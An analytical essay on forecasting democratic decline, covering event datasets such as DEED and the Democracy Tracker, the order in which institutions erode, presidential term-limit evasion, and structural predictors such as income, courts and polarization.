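Suppose the governing party's legislators pass a law in March 2015 enlarging the constitutional court from 9 judges to 15, and the president fills the six new seats in May. Journalists report both steps, and Freedom House describes them in its 2016 country report. A DEED coder reading the Freedom House report might produce this row.

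| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Freedom House year | 2016 |
| Start and end | March 2015 to May 2015 |
| Type | Symptom |
| Category | Reduction in judicial independence |
| Description | Parliament enlarges the constitutional court from 9 judges to 15 and the president fills the new seats |
| Actor | National legislature |
| Target | Highest court |
| V-Dem regime category | Electoral democracy |

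The category is easy to choose, because the codebook lists court-packing as an example of it. If legislators had enlarged the court by amending the constitution, the coder might reasonably have chosen "revision of the constitution" instead. The actor is harder to choose, because the coder can enter only one and the options include the president, the ruling party, the government and the legislature. A forecaster who searched for acts by heads of state would miss this row, although the president gained six allies on the court.

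The row also doesn't record how much the law mattered. Earlier versions rated each event's severity from 1 to 5, but the version 7 codebook lists no such variable, so the new court counts as much as the arrest of one journalist.

These events can also be hard to date. The codebook's Turkish example of lost judicial independence is Erdoğan's appointment of 14 of 19 Constitutional Court judges in 2017. But the rule that let the president name most of the court dates from the 2010 referendum, so a modeller who used 2017 would place the event seven years after the rules changed.

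DEED is better suited to training a model than to monitoring a government, because its latest events were already about two years old when version 7 came out in December 2025.

### Countries that never entered the data

For most of its history, DEED covered only countries whose democracy had already declined. According to the Democratic Erosion Consortium's *Case selection*, a country was eligible only if its score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index had dropped enough since 2000. Before version 5, the country also had to be a democracy when the decline began.

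Modellers cannot count false alarms in a dataset that admits only countries where democracy declined. Suppose 20 governments pack their highest court, and democracy later declines in 8 of those countries. Court-packing is then followed by decline 40 percent of the time, but the dataset contains only those 8 cases, so court-packing appears to lead to decline every time. A modeller could still calculate recall, since every declining country is in the data, but not precision.

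The rule is also partly circular. The Liberal Democracy Index is based partly on how well courts constrain the executive, so a court-packing law can itself lower a country's score enough to bring it into the dataset.

The codebook for version 7 drops the rule, although the Democratic Erosion Consortium's *Learn About The Democratic Erosion Event Dataset Methodology* still states it. Coders have now read every Freedom House report from 2000 to 2023 for the countries in the dataset, including those with little erosion, but 20 countries still lack full coding. The data also include the older case studies, which add events for countries that students chose because democracy there seemed to be in trouble.

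*An Events-Based Approach* describes an early version of the dataset, in which the number of events rose sharply after 2000 and peaked in 2018, and warns that fuller coverage of recent years might explain the rise. In version 7 the number rises slowly, with a spike in 2020 that the Consortium attributes mainly to pandemic measures. The slower rise suggests that uneven coverage did explain the sharp rise in the early version.

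Each row's identifier shows its source, so a modeller who wants even coverage could keep only the events from Freedom House reports. This might drop some events that both a student and Freedom House described, depending on which label the coders kept when they merged the rows.

A newer project, *From Text to Events* (Wilson, Martin-Morales and Nelson 2026), avoids the selection problem by covering 228 countries, nearly the whole world. It used a large language model to extract nearly 200,000 events from Freedom House's reports for 1990 to 2024, and linked each event to the sentences it came from. If every country had a report every year, that would be about 25 events per country-year, four times as many as in DEED, evidently because the project counts smaller events. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, though the researchers report good agreement with human coders and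 existing datasets.

Both projects depend on what Freedom House's writers chose to mention. The writers may describe a change to a court's membership at length in Hungary but skip a similar one in a country that nobody is worried about. If so, even a dataset covering every country would contain too few false alarms.

### Monthly records

International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that promotes democracy, publishes a much faster record. Its *Democracy Tracker Methodology and User Guide* (2026) describes monthly reports that have covered 173 countries since August 2022 and appear by the middle of the following month. Analysts search news databases, check events against several independent sources where possible, and rate each event's effect on a five-point scale from exceptionally negative to exceptionally positive.

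Reports on Georgia for April 2025 include new laws that made failing to register as a "foreign agent" punishable by up to five years in prison and banned broadcasters from taking foreign money. Analysts rated the effect on press freedom and civil society as exceptionally negative.

The Tracker has covered countries with few events from the start, but it mostly leaves out repression that repeats. Except for national elections, analysts report an event only if it changes the status quo so much that it will very likely move the country's score in IDEA's democracy indices, or if it is very likely to have a significant impact within 12 months. A government that has jailed journalists every month for years may therefore appear in few reports. The ratings are relative to each country's situation, and IDEA warns against comparing them between countries or over time, so a modeller can't add them up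 into a global risk score.

The Tracker's "to watch" reports describe expected changes and are in effect forecasts with a 12-month deadline. In December 2025, for example, analysts flagged constitutional amendments in Zambia that added 70 constituency seats to parliament before the August 2026 election. The government had refused to publish the report on the new boundaries, and critics suspected gerrymandering. A researcher could estimate the analysts' precision by checking what share of "to watch" reports came true. The test would need copies of the Tracker saved at the time, because analysts sometimes add an event to an earlier month's record several months after it happened.

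The Machine Learning for Peace project at the University of Pennsylvania measured events by counting news articles. *Tracking Civic Space in Developing Countries* (Moratz, Springman and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 120 million articles from 65 developing countries between 2012 and 2024. Civic space means the freedoms people need to influence politics, such as speech, association and protest. The project's models sorted the articles into 20 kinds of event, including arrests, defamation cases, purges and legal changes.

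For each kind of event, the project published the share of a month's articles that reported it. If 20 of 1,000 articles concern a new media law, the share is 2 percent. If a football tournament then doubles the number of articles, the same 20 make up only 1 percent. One arrest that stays in the news for three months raises the share in all three. The share is a useful measure of how much attention events got, but it doesn't count them.

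This approach is especially weak at tracking media capture, because a leader who closes the independent newspapers also closes the outlets most likely to report it. The share of articles about repression can therefore fall as repression gets worse. In 2022 the Machine Learning for Peace team reviewed its local sources for bias and gave independent outlets extra weight in seven countries, including India and the Philippines. This helps only while some independent outlets survive. The project also revised eleven of its categories, so its earlier forecasts for them were no longer directly comparable with the data.

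The project's updates have ended. According to Machine Learning for Peace's *Civic Space*, the final data and forecasts cover events through November 2024.

| Dataset | Coverage | Delay | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEED version 7 | 156 countries, 2000–2023 | About two years | Next version to add 2024 and 2025 |
| Democracy Tracker | 173 countries, from August 2022 | Two to six weeks | Still running |
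| Machine Learning for Peace | 65 developing countries, 2012–2024 | Monthly updates while it ran | Ended with November 2024 |

In *Semantic Similarity Measures in Newspaper Text*, Vassallo, Philipp and other economists in Barcelona compare newspaper headlines with example headlines for three kinds of event: coups, attacks on the judiciary and evasion of term limits. Their software compares meanings, so it can find a court-packing story that never uses the word "court-packing". People then check selected cases. The method has wider coverage than Machine Learning for Peace. It includes more than 170 countries, whether or not their democracy has declined, so a researcher can count its false alarms.

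### Whether decline follows an order

If leaders usually attacked the courts first, the press next and elections last, a forecaster could raise the alarm at the first step. Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization*, looked for such an order in 69 declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2021. They used 31 V-Dem indicators of the limits placed on a government by parliament, courts and other state bodies (horizontal accountability), by the media and civil society (diagonal), and by voters (vertical). Using pairwise domination analysis, a method from evolutionary biology, they compared the indicators in all 465 possible pairs and built a general order from the results.

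Horizontal limits generally fell first, diagonal ones next and vertical ones last. The researchers had expected a different order, based on the political scientist Juan Linz's 1978 study of democratic breakdown. The declines Linz described typically began when violent anti-democratic movements provoked a government into restricting civil liberties, which would put diagonal limits first. A leader already in office who wants more power has less need to begin with civil liberties, since parliament and the courts are the bodies that can stop him.

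A revised version, *How Autocratization Unfolds* (2025), covers 63 declines up to 2022 and finds the same general order, except that in the current wave of autocratization the media and civil society tend to decline later than they did in earlier periods. The order was very similar in democracies that survived and those that broke down, so it is little help in predicting which outcome to expect.

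The 2022 version did report that declines typically ended in breakdown when they started with weaker oversight of the executive, a legislature less able to investigate, or a less independent election authority. But at least 77 percent of all finished episodes in the ERT data ended in breakdown, so these warning signs help a forecaster only if breakdown is clearly more common in the episodes that start with them.

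Other researchers disagree about the order. A study by Hellmeier and colleagues, cited by Sato and colleagues, looked at the eight countries that moved furthest toward autocracy from 2010 to 2020. Their governments typically repressed the media, universities and civil society before they tampered with formal institutions such as elections. The political scientists Natasha Wunsch and Philippe Blanchard found no clear sequence.

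Elections may be the last to decline in V-Dem's data partly because its experts rate them only in years when a country holds one, so an unfair election law doesn't affect the scores until the next election. In 2010, Hungary's parliament both rewrote the rules for its Constitutional Court and filled its Media Council. Monthly event data could show the order of changes like these, which yearly scores can't.

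Even if the average order is real, it may describe few individual countries. If courts decline before the media in 60 percent of cases, and the media before elections in 60 percent, the full sequence could fit anywhere from 20 to 60 percent of cases. A warning system that required the steps to occur in that order might miss four declines out of five. Its false-alarm rate would also be unknown, because Sato and colleagues studied only countries that did decline.

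A more robust alarm would ignore the order of attacks and count how many different institutions a government has attacked, for example sounding when it attacks two within 24 months. A modeller could test it on every country, including those where little happened, to see how often it gave a false alarm. The order that Sato and colleagues found would still help in choosing what to count, because an alarm that relied mainly on elections would often sound late.

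## Evasion of presidential term limits as an early sign

A presidential term limit sets a deadline that is known years ahead, whereas a government can attack the courts or the press at any time. A forecaster can therefore list the countries where a deadline falls in the next five years and watch what each president does about it.

In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) worked out the year in which each president's last permitted term ended in countries whose constitutions limited presidents' terms at any point after 2000. They counted 234 such deadlines in 106 countries, excluding those that had not passed by August 2018. According to Heyl and Llanos (2020), in *Presidential Term Limits in Africa and Latin America*, only four of 39 presidential systems in sub-Saharan Africa and four of 19 in Latin America had no presidential term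 limits in January 2020.

Attempts to evade term limits are also public. A term limit is a simple rule, so it is easy to see when a president breaks it. China's government routinely violates the constitution's guarantee of free speech without amending it, but it amended the constitution in 2018 so that Xi Jinping could remain president. The presidents whom Versteeg and colleagues studied all used some legal procedure instead of simply ignoring the limit, and this left a bill, a court ruling or a referendum that a forecaster can date.

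### Five ways past the limit

| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Writing a new constitution that restarts the count | 5 | 5 |
| Asking a court to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a placeholder successor | 6 | 2 |
| Delaying the election | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

These are the counts of Versteeg and colleagues, who sorted each attempt by its main method.

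In Rwanda, 3.6 million people signed petitions in 2015 asking parliament to let Paul Kagame run again, and 98.9 percent of voters then approved a constitutional amendment. It allowed Kagame alone one more seven-year term, followed by a new limit of two five-year terms that doesn't count his earlier ones, so he could stay in office until 2034.

Abdoulaye Wade of Senegal sought a third term by arguing that his first did not count toward the two-term limit, because it had begun before he brought the limit back. The Constitutional Council agreed and let him run in 2012. He lost the election after intense protests.

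Nicaragua's Supreme Court reinterpreted the country's term limits in 2009, allowing Daniel Ortega to stand again despite the constitution. Gedan's *The Threat to Latin American Term Limits* describes similar rulings in Bolivia, El Salvador and Honduras. The judges drew on international human-rights treaties, arguing in effect that a limit violates the president's own right to stand for election.

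Joseph Kabila of the Democratic Republic of Congo used a delayed election to stay in office past his term limit. His last term ended in December 2016, but the country did not vote until December 2018.

Installing a **placeholder** is the least reliable way to evade term limits, because the successor may prefer to govern. Vladimir Putin got the presidency back from Dmitry Medvedev, but Rafael Correa of Ecuador did not get it back from his former vice president, Lenín Moreno, who won the 2017 election with his support. The next year Moreno held a referendum that restored the term limit and barred Correa from returning to the presidency.

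### How often presidents try, and what stops them

The 60 attempts amount to 26 percent of the 234 deadlines. Some presidents died, resigned or lost an election before their deadline. Of those who reached it, about a third tried to stay, and outside the strongest democracies about half did. These base rates are very high compared with that of self-coups, which by Goldsmith's count have a little over a 1 percent chance of happening in the average country in a given year.

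Of the 60 presidents who tried to evade term limits, 46 had first taken power by election. Two thirds of the attempts succeeded. Among attempts to amend the constitution, larger requests unexpectedly succeeded more often. All sixteen presidents who asked to abolish the limit succeeded, while eleven of the fifteen who asked for an extra term failed. Versteeg and colleagues think that only very powerful presidents dare to ask for abolition. The perfect record for abolition also depends on how they code a leader who asks twice. Bakili Muluzi of Malawi tried to abolish the limit in 2002 and fell three votes short in parliament. His later proposal for a third term died in committee.

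Popular resistance stopped twelve of the fifteen failed amendments. In Paraguay in 2017, President Horacio Cartes had majorities in both chambers and the support of two former presidents who also wanted to run again. Protesters burned part of the Congress building, the Catholic Church opposed him, and he gave up. In Zambia and Nigeria, the president's own party turned against him. Only one amendment failed in court, when Colombia's Constitutional Court refused Álvaro Uribe a third term in 2010. Courts contributed to 30 percent of the successful attempts, so Versteeg and colleagues advise opponents to organise protests rather than trust judges.

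This advice calls for some caution, for two reasons. Versteeg and colleagues counted a proposal that never became formal as an attempt partly on the basis of whether it caused unrest, so a president who quietly dropped the idea because his lawyers warned him that judges would block it would not appear in the data. The period they studied also begins just after a counterexample. In March 1999, according to Zhu, Argentina's Supreme Court unanimously rejected Carlos Menem's argument that his first term did not count.

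The rate of attempts to evade term limits has changed over time, at least in Africa. In *Autocratisation by Term Limits Manipulation in Sub-Saharan Africa*, Cassani (2020) found 44 term-limit deadlines between 1990 and 2018 and 21 attempts to get past them.

| Period | Deadlines | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 2001–2010 | 24 | 13 | 54% |
| 2011–2018 | 16 | 5 | 31% |

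The numbers are small enough that two more attempts in the last period would have raised its share to 44 percent. But presidents are probably less likely to try to evade term limits where their predecessors left on time, as they had in several African countries by 2018.

The type of limit may matter as well. *Constitutional End Games* (Dixon and Landau, 2020) argues that would-be authoritarians are more likely to obey a limit that makes them sit out a term than one that bars them for life, because they can expect to return to office. If so, a forecaster should assign a lower risk of evasion to countries with the softer rule, but keep monitoring their former presidents.

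In a sample of 1,028 leaders since 1945, Zhu found that income, economic growth, population and the leader's age made no clear difference to whether a leader tried to extend his time in office. The only strong predictor was a personalist regime, meaning a dictatorship that depends on one person rather than on a party or an army. Zhu's estimate implies that a leader with a 7 percent chance of trying in a democracy would have about a 23 percent chance in a personalist regime. But Zhu measured regime type in the year of the attempt for leaders who tried, and in the middle of their tenure for those who did not. Some leaders who tried may have made their regimes personalist in the years before the attempt, in which case the predictor would have been weaker a few years earlier.

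### Cases from 2024 to 2026

Presidents can combine methods of evading term limits, as Nayib Bukele did in El Salvador. The constitution barred immediate re-election when he took office in 2019. In May 2021 his allies in the legislature replaced the judges of the constitutional chamber, and in September the new judges ruled that he could run again. He won a second term in February 2024. On 31 July 2025 the legislature abolished the limit, by 57 votes to 3, and lengthened the term from five years to six.

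Togo's parliament adopted a new constitution in 2024 that moved executive power from the president to a president of the council of ministers, who is chosen by parliament and has no term limit. Faure Gnassingbé, who had been president since 2005, took the new post in May 2025. In Côte d'Ivoire, Alassane Ouattara won a fourth term in October 2025 after arguing that the 2016 constitution had reset his term count.

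The United States is a harder case to code. *The Twice and Future President* (Mulholland 2025) describes "Trump 2028" merchandise sold by the Trump Organization and remarks by Donald Trump suggesting he was open to a third term. Versteeg and colleagues did not count similar jokes from his first term as an attempt to evade term limits, because they required a formal proposal or at least some concrete step. A forecaster should write such a test into the question beforehand to avoid disputes over whether selling merchandise counts as a concrete step.

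### Before or after the fall in democracy scores

Heyl and Llanos call the abolition of a term limit "usually the last step in a series of institutional assaults" through which a president has already gathered power. If they are right, it often comes too late to be most useful as an early sign. A president normally needs a friendly legislature or court to change the rule, and he has to get one first.

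Four Latin American democracies whose decline V-Dem's episodes data date to the early years of one leader, or just before, fit this description.

| Country | Decline begins | Leader takes office | First step past the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolivia | 2006 | Evo Morales, 2006 | 2009, new constitution allows immediate re-election |
| Nicaragua | 2006 | Daniel Ortega, 2007 | 2009, court ruling |
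| Ecuador | 2007 | Rafael Correa, 2007 | 2008, new constitution allows immediate re-election |
| El Salvador | 2018 | Nayib Bukele, 2019 | 2021, court ruling |

In all four cases, the leader evaded the term limit one to three years after the scores began to fall. In Nicaragua, democracy had already broken down by then. In Bolivia it broke down ten years later, and in Ecuador it survived. Evasion therefore came too late to predict the start of these declines, though in Bolivia it came early enough to warn of the breakdown.

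Evasion of term limits could alert a forecaster before V-Dem's data do, because V-Dem's rules for identifying episodes of democratic decline can take years to confirm one. El Salvador's court ruling allowing immediate presidential re-election, for example, was in the news in September 2021.

These four cases can't show how often an evasion is a false alarm, because democracy declined in all of them. There seems to be no published count of how many evasions are followed by an autocratization episode, or of how many episodes contain no evasion. The calendar of Versteeg and colleagues would make the first count possible, since it includes the 174 deadlines that passed without an attempt as well as the 60 with one. A modeller would have to date each attempt by its first formal step, because Versteeg and colleagues record it in the year the term expired, which could be several years after the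 president acted. Measuring predictors in that year would leak information from after the attempt into the forecast.

Some leaders who evade term limits do not go on to seize power. Fernando Henrique Cardoso of Brazil and Danilo Medina of the Dominican Republic both changed the rules to get a second term, served it and left office. According to Zhu, many Latin American leaders do the same, and attempts there to go beyond one extra term often fail. Forecasters should therefore treat one additional term as a much weaker warning than abolishing term limits.

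It is also easy to find countries where democracy declined without any evasion of term limits. Nord and colleagues' 2026 list of countries where democracy is declining includes Mexico, Hungary and El Salvador, all because of what their governments did. Of the three, only El Salvador's leader evaded a term limit. Mexico has kept its ban on presidential re-election, and Hungary's prime minister had no limit to evade.

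The sign also means different things in democracies and autocracies. In an autocracy, evasion is more likely and easier to predict, but the country's democracy score may hardly change, as in China. Evasion may instead predict how the leader's rule will end. Zhu cites a finding by the political scientist Alexander Baturo that 62 percent of leaders who extended their terms in non-democracies since 1945 were later overthrown or assassinated in office. But dictators often lose power violently anyway, so forecasters would need the same figure for autocrats who did not extend their terms before they could call this a warning.

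Attempts to evade term limits are rarer in democracies, and their outcomes are less certain. *Time to go* (Cassani and Tomini, 2024), a study of the African countries where limits held, found that democracy was decisive where a leader threatened the limit or was likely to. A forecaster might therefore use the state of a country's democracy mainly to predict whether an attempt will succeed, and the date the leader's final term ends to predict when it will come.

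### Who escapes the calendar

Prime ministers in parliamentary systems usually have no term limit, so a forecaster watching for leaders nearing their limits would have had no warning about Viktor Orbán in sixteen years. A president can also move his country to such a system, as happened with Togo's new constitution.

Watching for evasion of term limits can also miss leaders who seize power in their first term. Alberto Fujimori closed Peru's Congress less than two years after he took office, with more than three years left in his term. A leader who faces a hostile legislature or a criminal investigation has reasons to seize power that are unrelated to the end of his term.

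Some presidents remove the limit years before it would force them out. Xi Jinping did so five years early, Emomali Rahmon of Tajikistan four years early, in 2016, and Paul Biya of Cameroon three. A watch list that covered only the final two years of each term would have included Cartes in Paraguay but none of these three. Listing presidents from the start of their last permitted term would include most of those who act early, but the list would be much longer. It would still leave out presidents such as Abdou Diouf of Senegal, who had the limit removed in 1998, well before it would have forced him out, and lost the 2000 election.

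### Whether voters can choose a longer term

Defenders of longer terms object that a limit stops voters from keeping a leader they like. Kagame presented his third term as something Rwandans had asked for. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins 2011) describes a limit as a country's commitment to restrict its future freedom to keep a popular leader, which works as a default that enough political support can override. If so, a change approved by a parliamentary supermajority and a referendum would be democracy working as designed, and a forecaster who counted it as a warning would be treating a policy preference as a threat.

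The usual reply is that a vote on the limit is not a fair test, because the incumbent controls the budget, patronage and much of the news coverage. Presidents who stood for re-election won about 70 percent of the time in 2,230 contested elections between 1788 and 2008, according to a study by Adam Przeworski that Heyl and Llanos cite. This figure overstates the advantage of office, since unpopular presidents often do not run. *Manipulating Term Limits in Latin America* (Corrales and Penfold, 2014) gives more direct evidence, finding that the right to re-election increased incumbents' advantage across 125 presidential elections in eighteen countries between 1953 and 2012. Cassani adds that ruling parties do worse when they have to run a new candidate, so a limit helps the opposition even if it only forces one member of the ruling party to replace another.

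Where criticism is dangerous, it is also hard to know what voters want. People may tell pollsters they support the president until a protest shows them how many others do not. This may be why so many presidents misjudged their chances.

The best way to separate the two kinds of change is to ask whether the sitting president benefits. South Korean politicians have often proposed replacing the single five-year presidential term, but by the time of Versteeg and colleagues' study nobody had proposed letting the sitting president serve again. Only six of the study's 60 cases were meant to help someone other than the incumbent. A forecaster could exclude those six and count every change that lets the current president stay, however many people voted for it. Cardoso's second term would still be counted, so the forecaster would also need to record whether each change left any limit in place.

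## Conditions that precede autocratization in democracies

Forecasters can use term limits to anticipate when a president may try to stay in office. To identify which democracies are vulnerable, researchers have mostly studied conditions that change slowly, such as a country's wealth, the strength of its courts and how long it has been a democracy. Their findings depend on whether they study the start of a decline or the breakdown that often follows.

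### Avoiding a decline and surviving one

In *How democracies prevail*, Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021) used V-Dem's episodes data to model the onset of autocratization and democratic breakdown separately. Between 1900 and 2019, autocratization episodes began in 96 of the 4,374 country-years in which a democracy was not already declining, or about 2.2 percent. The risk of breakdown is much greater once an episode is under way, since 77 percent of finished episodes ended in breakdown.

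The researchers' first model estimates the chance that an episode of autocratization begins in a given year. Their second uses only the years inside episodes and estimates the chance that democracy survives each year. The countries in the second model are not a random sample. For example, if rich democracies rarely start to decline, the few that do may be unusual in ways that no dataset records. The second model therefore first estimates how likely each democracy was to be in an episode, then corrects for that likelihood. The researchers measured every predictor except coups a year before the outcome.

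| Condition | Goes with avoiding a decline | Goes with surviving one |
|---|---|---|
| Courts that constrain the executive | Yes | Yes |
| A legislature that constrains the executive | No clear link | No clear link |
| More past experience of democracy | Yes | Yes |
| Higher income per person | Yes | No clear link |
| More democratic neighbours | No clear link | Yes |
| No military coup | Yes | Yes |

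Boese and colleagues make no firm causal claims because their data are observational. The first column also mixes democracies that withstood an attack with democracies that nobody attacked. Van Lit (2026), in *Autocratic Counterfactuals*, compares the second kind to a driver who wears no seatbelt and has never had an accident. The driver's clean record is no evidence of protection. A condition associated with avoiding declines may strengthen a democracy's defences, or it may only be common where no leader has attacked democracy.

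### Income, inequality and growth

In 1959 the political sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset argued that the richer a nation is, the better its chances of sustaining democracy. Boese and colleagues found partial support for this, with richer democracies less likely to start declining but no more likely to survive once they had. They suggest that prosperity makes people less willing to support politicians who would undermine democracy, and that it matters less once the decline has begun.

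*Why Democracies Survive*, a *Journal of Democracy* essay on the years 1920 to 2019, makes a stronger case for income. It argues that high economic development still sustains multiparty politics, and that democracies that backslid have more often survived than broken down. This seems to contradict the 77 percent figure, probably largely because the two sides count different cases. V-Dem's 0.10 threshold leaves out milder cases, which countries usually survive. Kaufman (2025) likewise points to a much larger number of backsliding episodes that do not end in outright reversion, and thinks most rich and middle-income democracies have considerable reserves of strength.

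Income is therefore a better guide to whether a democracy will collapse than to whether it will become less democratic. Van Lit's list of declines that began under elected leaders includes Greece, Slovenia and, twice, South Korea. The finding that income doesn't help at the second stage is also less certain than it looks, because Boese and colleagues had only 352 country-years inside episodes, presumably few of them from rich countries.

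According to *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy*, published by the American teachers' union AFT, studies from the era of coups found wealthy and old democracies the most resilient. The United States, the oldest democracy and one of the wealthiest, has since shown signs of weakening, which has led researchers to reconsider how wealth protects democracies. In *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, Rau and Stokes (2024) tested whether inequality explains such cases. Coup-era studies had given mixed evidence on inequality, and Rau and Stokes saw a danger in generalising from one rich, old and unequal country. In *Professor Stokes*, a later interview with the European Center for Populism Studies, Stokes described a "direct, almost organic effect" of inequality on polarization and said that the two together create fertile ground for backsliding.

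Economic growth is harder to use as a predictor than income because a recession may have opposite effects in poorer and richer countries. Debowicz et al. (2025), in *Income and the eventual rise of democracy*, argue that contractions lead to more political rights in poorer countries, while expansions do so in richer ones. A model that assumes growth has the same effect everywhere would average the two and might find almost no effect.

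A crisis can also push a sitting leader towards giving power away. In *Regime Transitions Revisited*, Djuve (2021) describes how hard times anger the public and split the leader's allies, and why a leader who expects to be thrown out may prefer to negotiate a move to democracy. A forecaster can expect a crisis to put pressure on the leader, but can't tell from the crisis alone whether the leader will respond by making concessions or by closing parliament.

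### Courts, legislatures and past experience

Strong courts are associated with democratic resilience both before and after decline begins, but the association is stronger after. Boese and colleagues estimate that even democracies with only moderately strong courts seldom start to decline, so better courts add little at that stage. Once decline has begun, democracies with weak or middling courts are much less likely to survive than those with strong courts.

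That second result may partly reflect what the leader has already done, because the researchers measured the courts one year before each outcome, not at the start of the episode. For Hungary's breakdown in 2018, the model would use the state of the Constitutional Court in 2017, years after Fidesz had packed it. Weak courts are a good warning sign in such a case, but they don't show that a stronger court in 2009 would have stopped Orbán.

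Djuve proposes that incumbents are most likely to seize power when the constraints on them are moderate. A leader who faces almost no constraints has little to gain by removing them, and one who faces strong constraints will probably fail. With moderate constraints, a leader has both a motive and an opportunity. This is compatible with the results on courts if most democracies have more than moderate constraints, so that adding more lowers the risk. Applying those results to dictatorships would be misleading, because a little more constraint might raise the risk there.

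Van Lit tested whether institutions protect democracies by pairing each decline with a similar democracy that escaped one. The study covers 50 declines that began in democracies from 1990 to 2021 and that van Lit classifies as incumbent-led. For each decline, an algorithm searched the same region for another democracy that had nearly the same scores on a group of related institutions over two years but did not decline afterwards. The institution being tested was left out of the matching. If it protects democracies, it should on average be stronger in the countries that escaped. For example, in the test of whether the legislature investigates the executive, the closest match for Hungary in 2004 and 2005 was Albania in 2013 and 2014.

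Van Lit ran 21 such comparisons, and no formal institution made a consistent difference. Each comparison had at most 48 pairs, and van Lit warns that the lack of evidence doesn't show that institutions have no effect. Comparisons with so few pairs would fail to detect an effect as small as the one courts have on the start of declines, so this result doesn't refute the earlier finding.

The list of declines also adds some noise. It includes Moldova and Lesotho, which Williamson and colleagues left out of theirs, and it dates Hungary's decline from 2006, so the Hungarian comparison describes the country before Orbán took office.

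Boese and colleagues found that democratic stock, a measure of how much democracy a country has had in its past, predicts better than courts do which democracies will avoid the start of a decline. This could be because, over time, parties and courts become established, losing politicians learn that they will get another chance, and citizens come to expect elections. Old democracies may also have lasted because of other advantages they had all along.

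A long record of elections does not guarantee that a democracy will survive. Mali had held elections for twenty years and seemed set for a third peaceful transfer of power in 2012, until soldiers seized power that March. Corruption, weak parties and a rebellion in the north had already undermined the system, though many observers had thought it strong because it had lasted so long.

### Polarization

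Of the conditions van Lit compared, only ideological polarization made a consistent difference. V-Dem's experts score it by how far differences of opinion on major issues lead to clashes. Less polarized democracies were less likely to start declining, and this result was statistically significant in all six versions of the model, including those with controls for income, population and the previous year's EDI.

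The estimated effect is very large and very uncertain. By the smallest of the six estimates, a country that scored one tenth of the scale lower on polarization than its match had about 80 percent lower odds of a decline (the odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 20 to about 96 percent lower. Estimates that reach statistical significance in small samples also tend to be too large.

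The number of comparisons is another reason for caution. Even if none of the 21 conditions mattered, we would expect about one to look significant by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold. The six versions of the model reuse the same pairs of countries, so they aren't six independent confirmations. A related measure, of whether society has split into hostile political camps, showed no clear effect, though only 28 declines had a usable match.

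Polarization remains a plausible precondition for autocratization, because voters who fear the other side may forgive a leader on their own side for breaking rules. But it is a less independent condition than income. Van Lit cites research showing that politicians' behaviour shapes polarization among citizens, so a high polarization score may result from an ambitious leader's campaign rather than a condition that preceded him.

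### Neighbours and waves

Democracies with democratic neighbours don't seem less likely to start declining, but they are more likely to survive a decline. Boese and colleagues expected this, reasoning that a would-be autocrat finds it harder to dismantle democracy in a democratic region. They measured how democratic a country's neighbours were by the average Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) of the other countries in its region, which changes slowly.

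Upheaval in neighbouring countries may matter more for timing. Randahl (2025) shows in *Inexorable Force or Dying Wave?* that regime changes cluster by region and that a country is most likely to change regime again soon after its last change. For example, the protests in Tunisia that set off the Arab Spring spread to Egypt, Libya and Bahrain. Changes toward and away from democracy both cluster, so a regime change nearby raises the chance of another without indicating its direction.

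The number of new democratic declines has risen much faster than the risk to each democracy, because the number of democracies has also grown. Of the 96 episodes that Boese and colleagues counted, 59 began after 1992. New declines rose from 0.4 to 2.2 per year, but the yearly risk for each democracy rose only from about 2 percent to about 3 percent.

Randahl simulated the political history of every independent state from 1789 to 2023 a thousand times, with regional and global contagion but no change in the underlying process. Waves still appeared, and a fall in world democracy like the present one was rare but not implausible. The real process may have changed, but forecasters can't infer a new and more dangerous era from a wave alone.

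### Conditions that separate incumbents from coup-makers

The models of Boese and colleagues do not distinguish a decline started by soldiers from one started by a president. In *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018) used the Historical Regimes Data to compare the ways regimes end. They ran a separate model for each type of ending, with the same predictors, on data from 1789 to 2014.

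| Condition | Coup | Popular uprising | Change guided by the incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate level of democracy | Higher risk | Pattern less clear | Higher risk |
| Slow or negative growth | Higher risk | Higher risk | No clear link |
| Low income | No clear link | Higher risk | No clear link |

A recession therefore points to a threat from people other than the leader. An intermediate level of democracy is associated with a higher risk of both coups and incumbent-guided change, so a forecaster can't use it to tell which to expect. Djuve and colleagues estimate that the risk of a coup peaks at an EDI of about 0.35 and the risk of guided change at about 0.37. Both peaks are below 0.5, the minimum for an electoral democracy, so the democracies closest to that minimum face the most risk. The odds of a coup are about 7 times as high at 0.5 as at 0.8, and the odds of guided change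 are about 20 times as high.

The figure of 20 does not measure the risk of power grabs. "Guided" change includes leaders who liberalised their regimes, monarchies that merged and colonies that received self-rule, while self-coups are a separate category that the model excludes. The result shows that leaders in half-democratic countries change the rules more often, but the changes may be toward or away from democracy. In Djuve's later work on executive constraints, which covers takeovers specifically, the risk is also highest in the middle of the range.

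A coup model used to forecast executive takeovers would therefore get the effect of a country's level of democracy roughly right but raise false alarms during recessions.

### Why a significant predictor can forecast badly

Djuve and colleagues found a clearly significant link between lower growth and coups in 12,404 observations. A result is statistically significant if chance alone would seldom produce it, and with enough data even a tiny effect qualifies. If growth was measured in percentage points, as is usual, a fall from 3 percent growth to a 7 percent contraction raises the odds of a coup by about 9 percent, which would increase a 2 percent chance to about 2.2 percent. That would hardly change a forecast, though the finding may be important for a theory of coups.

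A condition with a larger effect can also be a poor predictor if it changes slowly. Suppose 30 of 100 democracies have little experience of democracy, and 5 percent of those start to decline each year, compared with 1 percent of the others.

| Group | Democracies | Yearly risk | Expected declines a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little experience | 30 | 5% | 1.5 |
| Long experience | 70 | 1% | 0.7 |
| All | 100 | 2.2% | 2.2 |

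After 44 years there would be 4,400 country-years and about 97 declines, close to the real totals for 1900 to 2019. About 66 of the declines would be in the inexperienced group. A gap that wide would almost never occur by chance, and the result would deserve publication.

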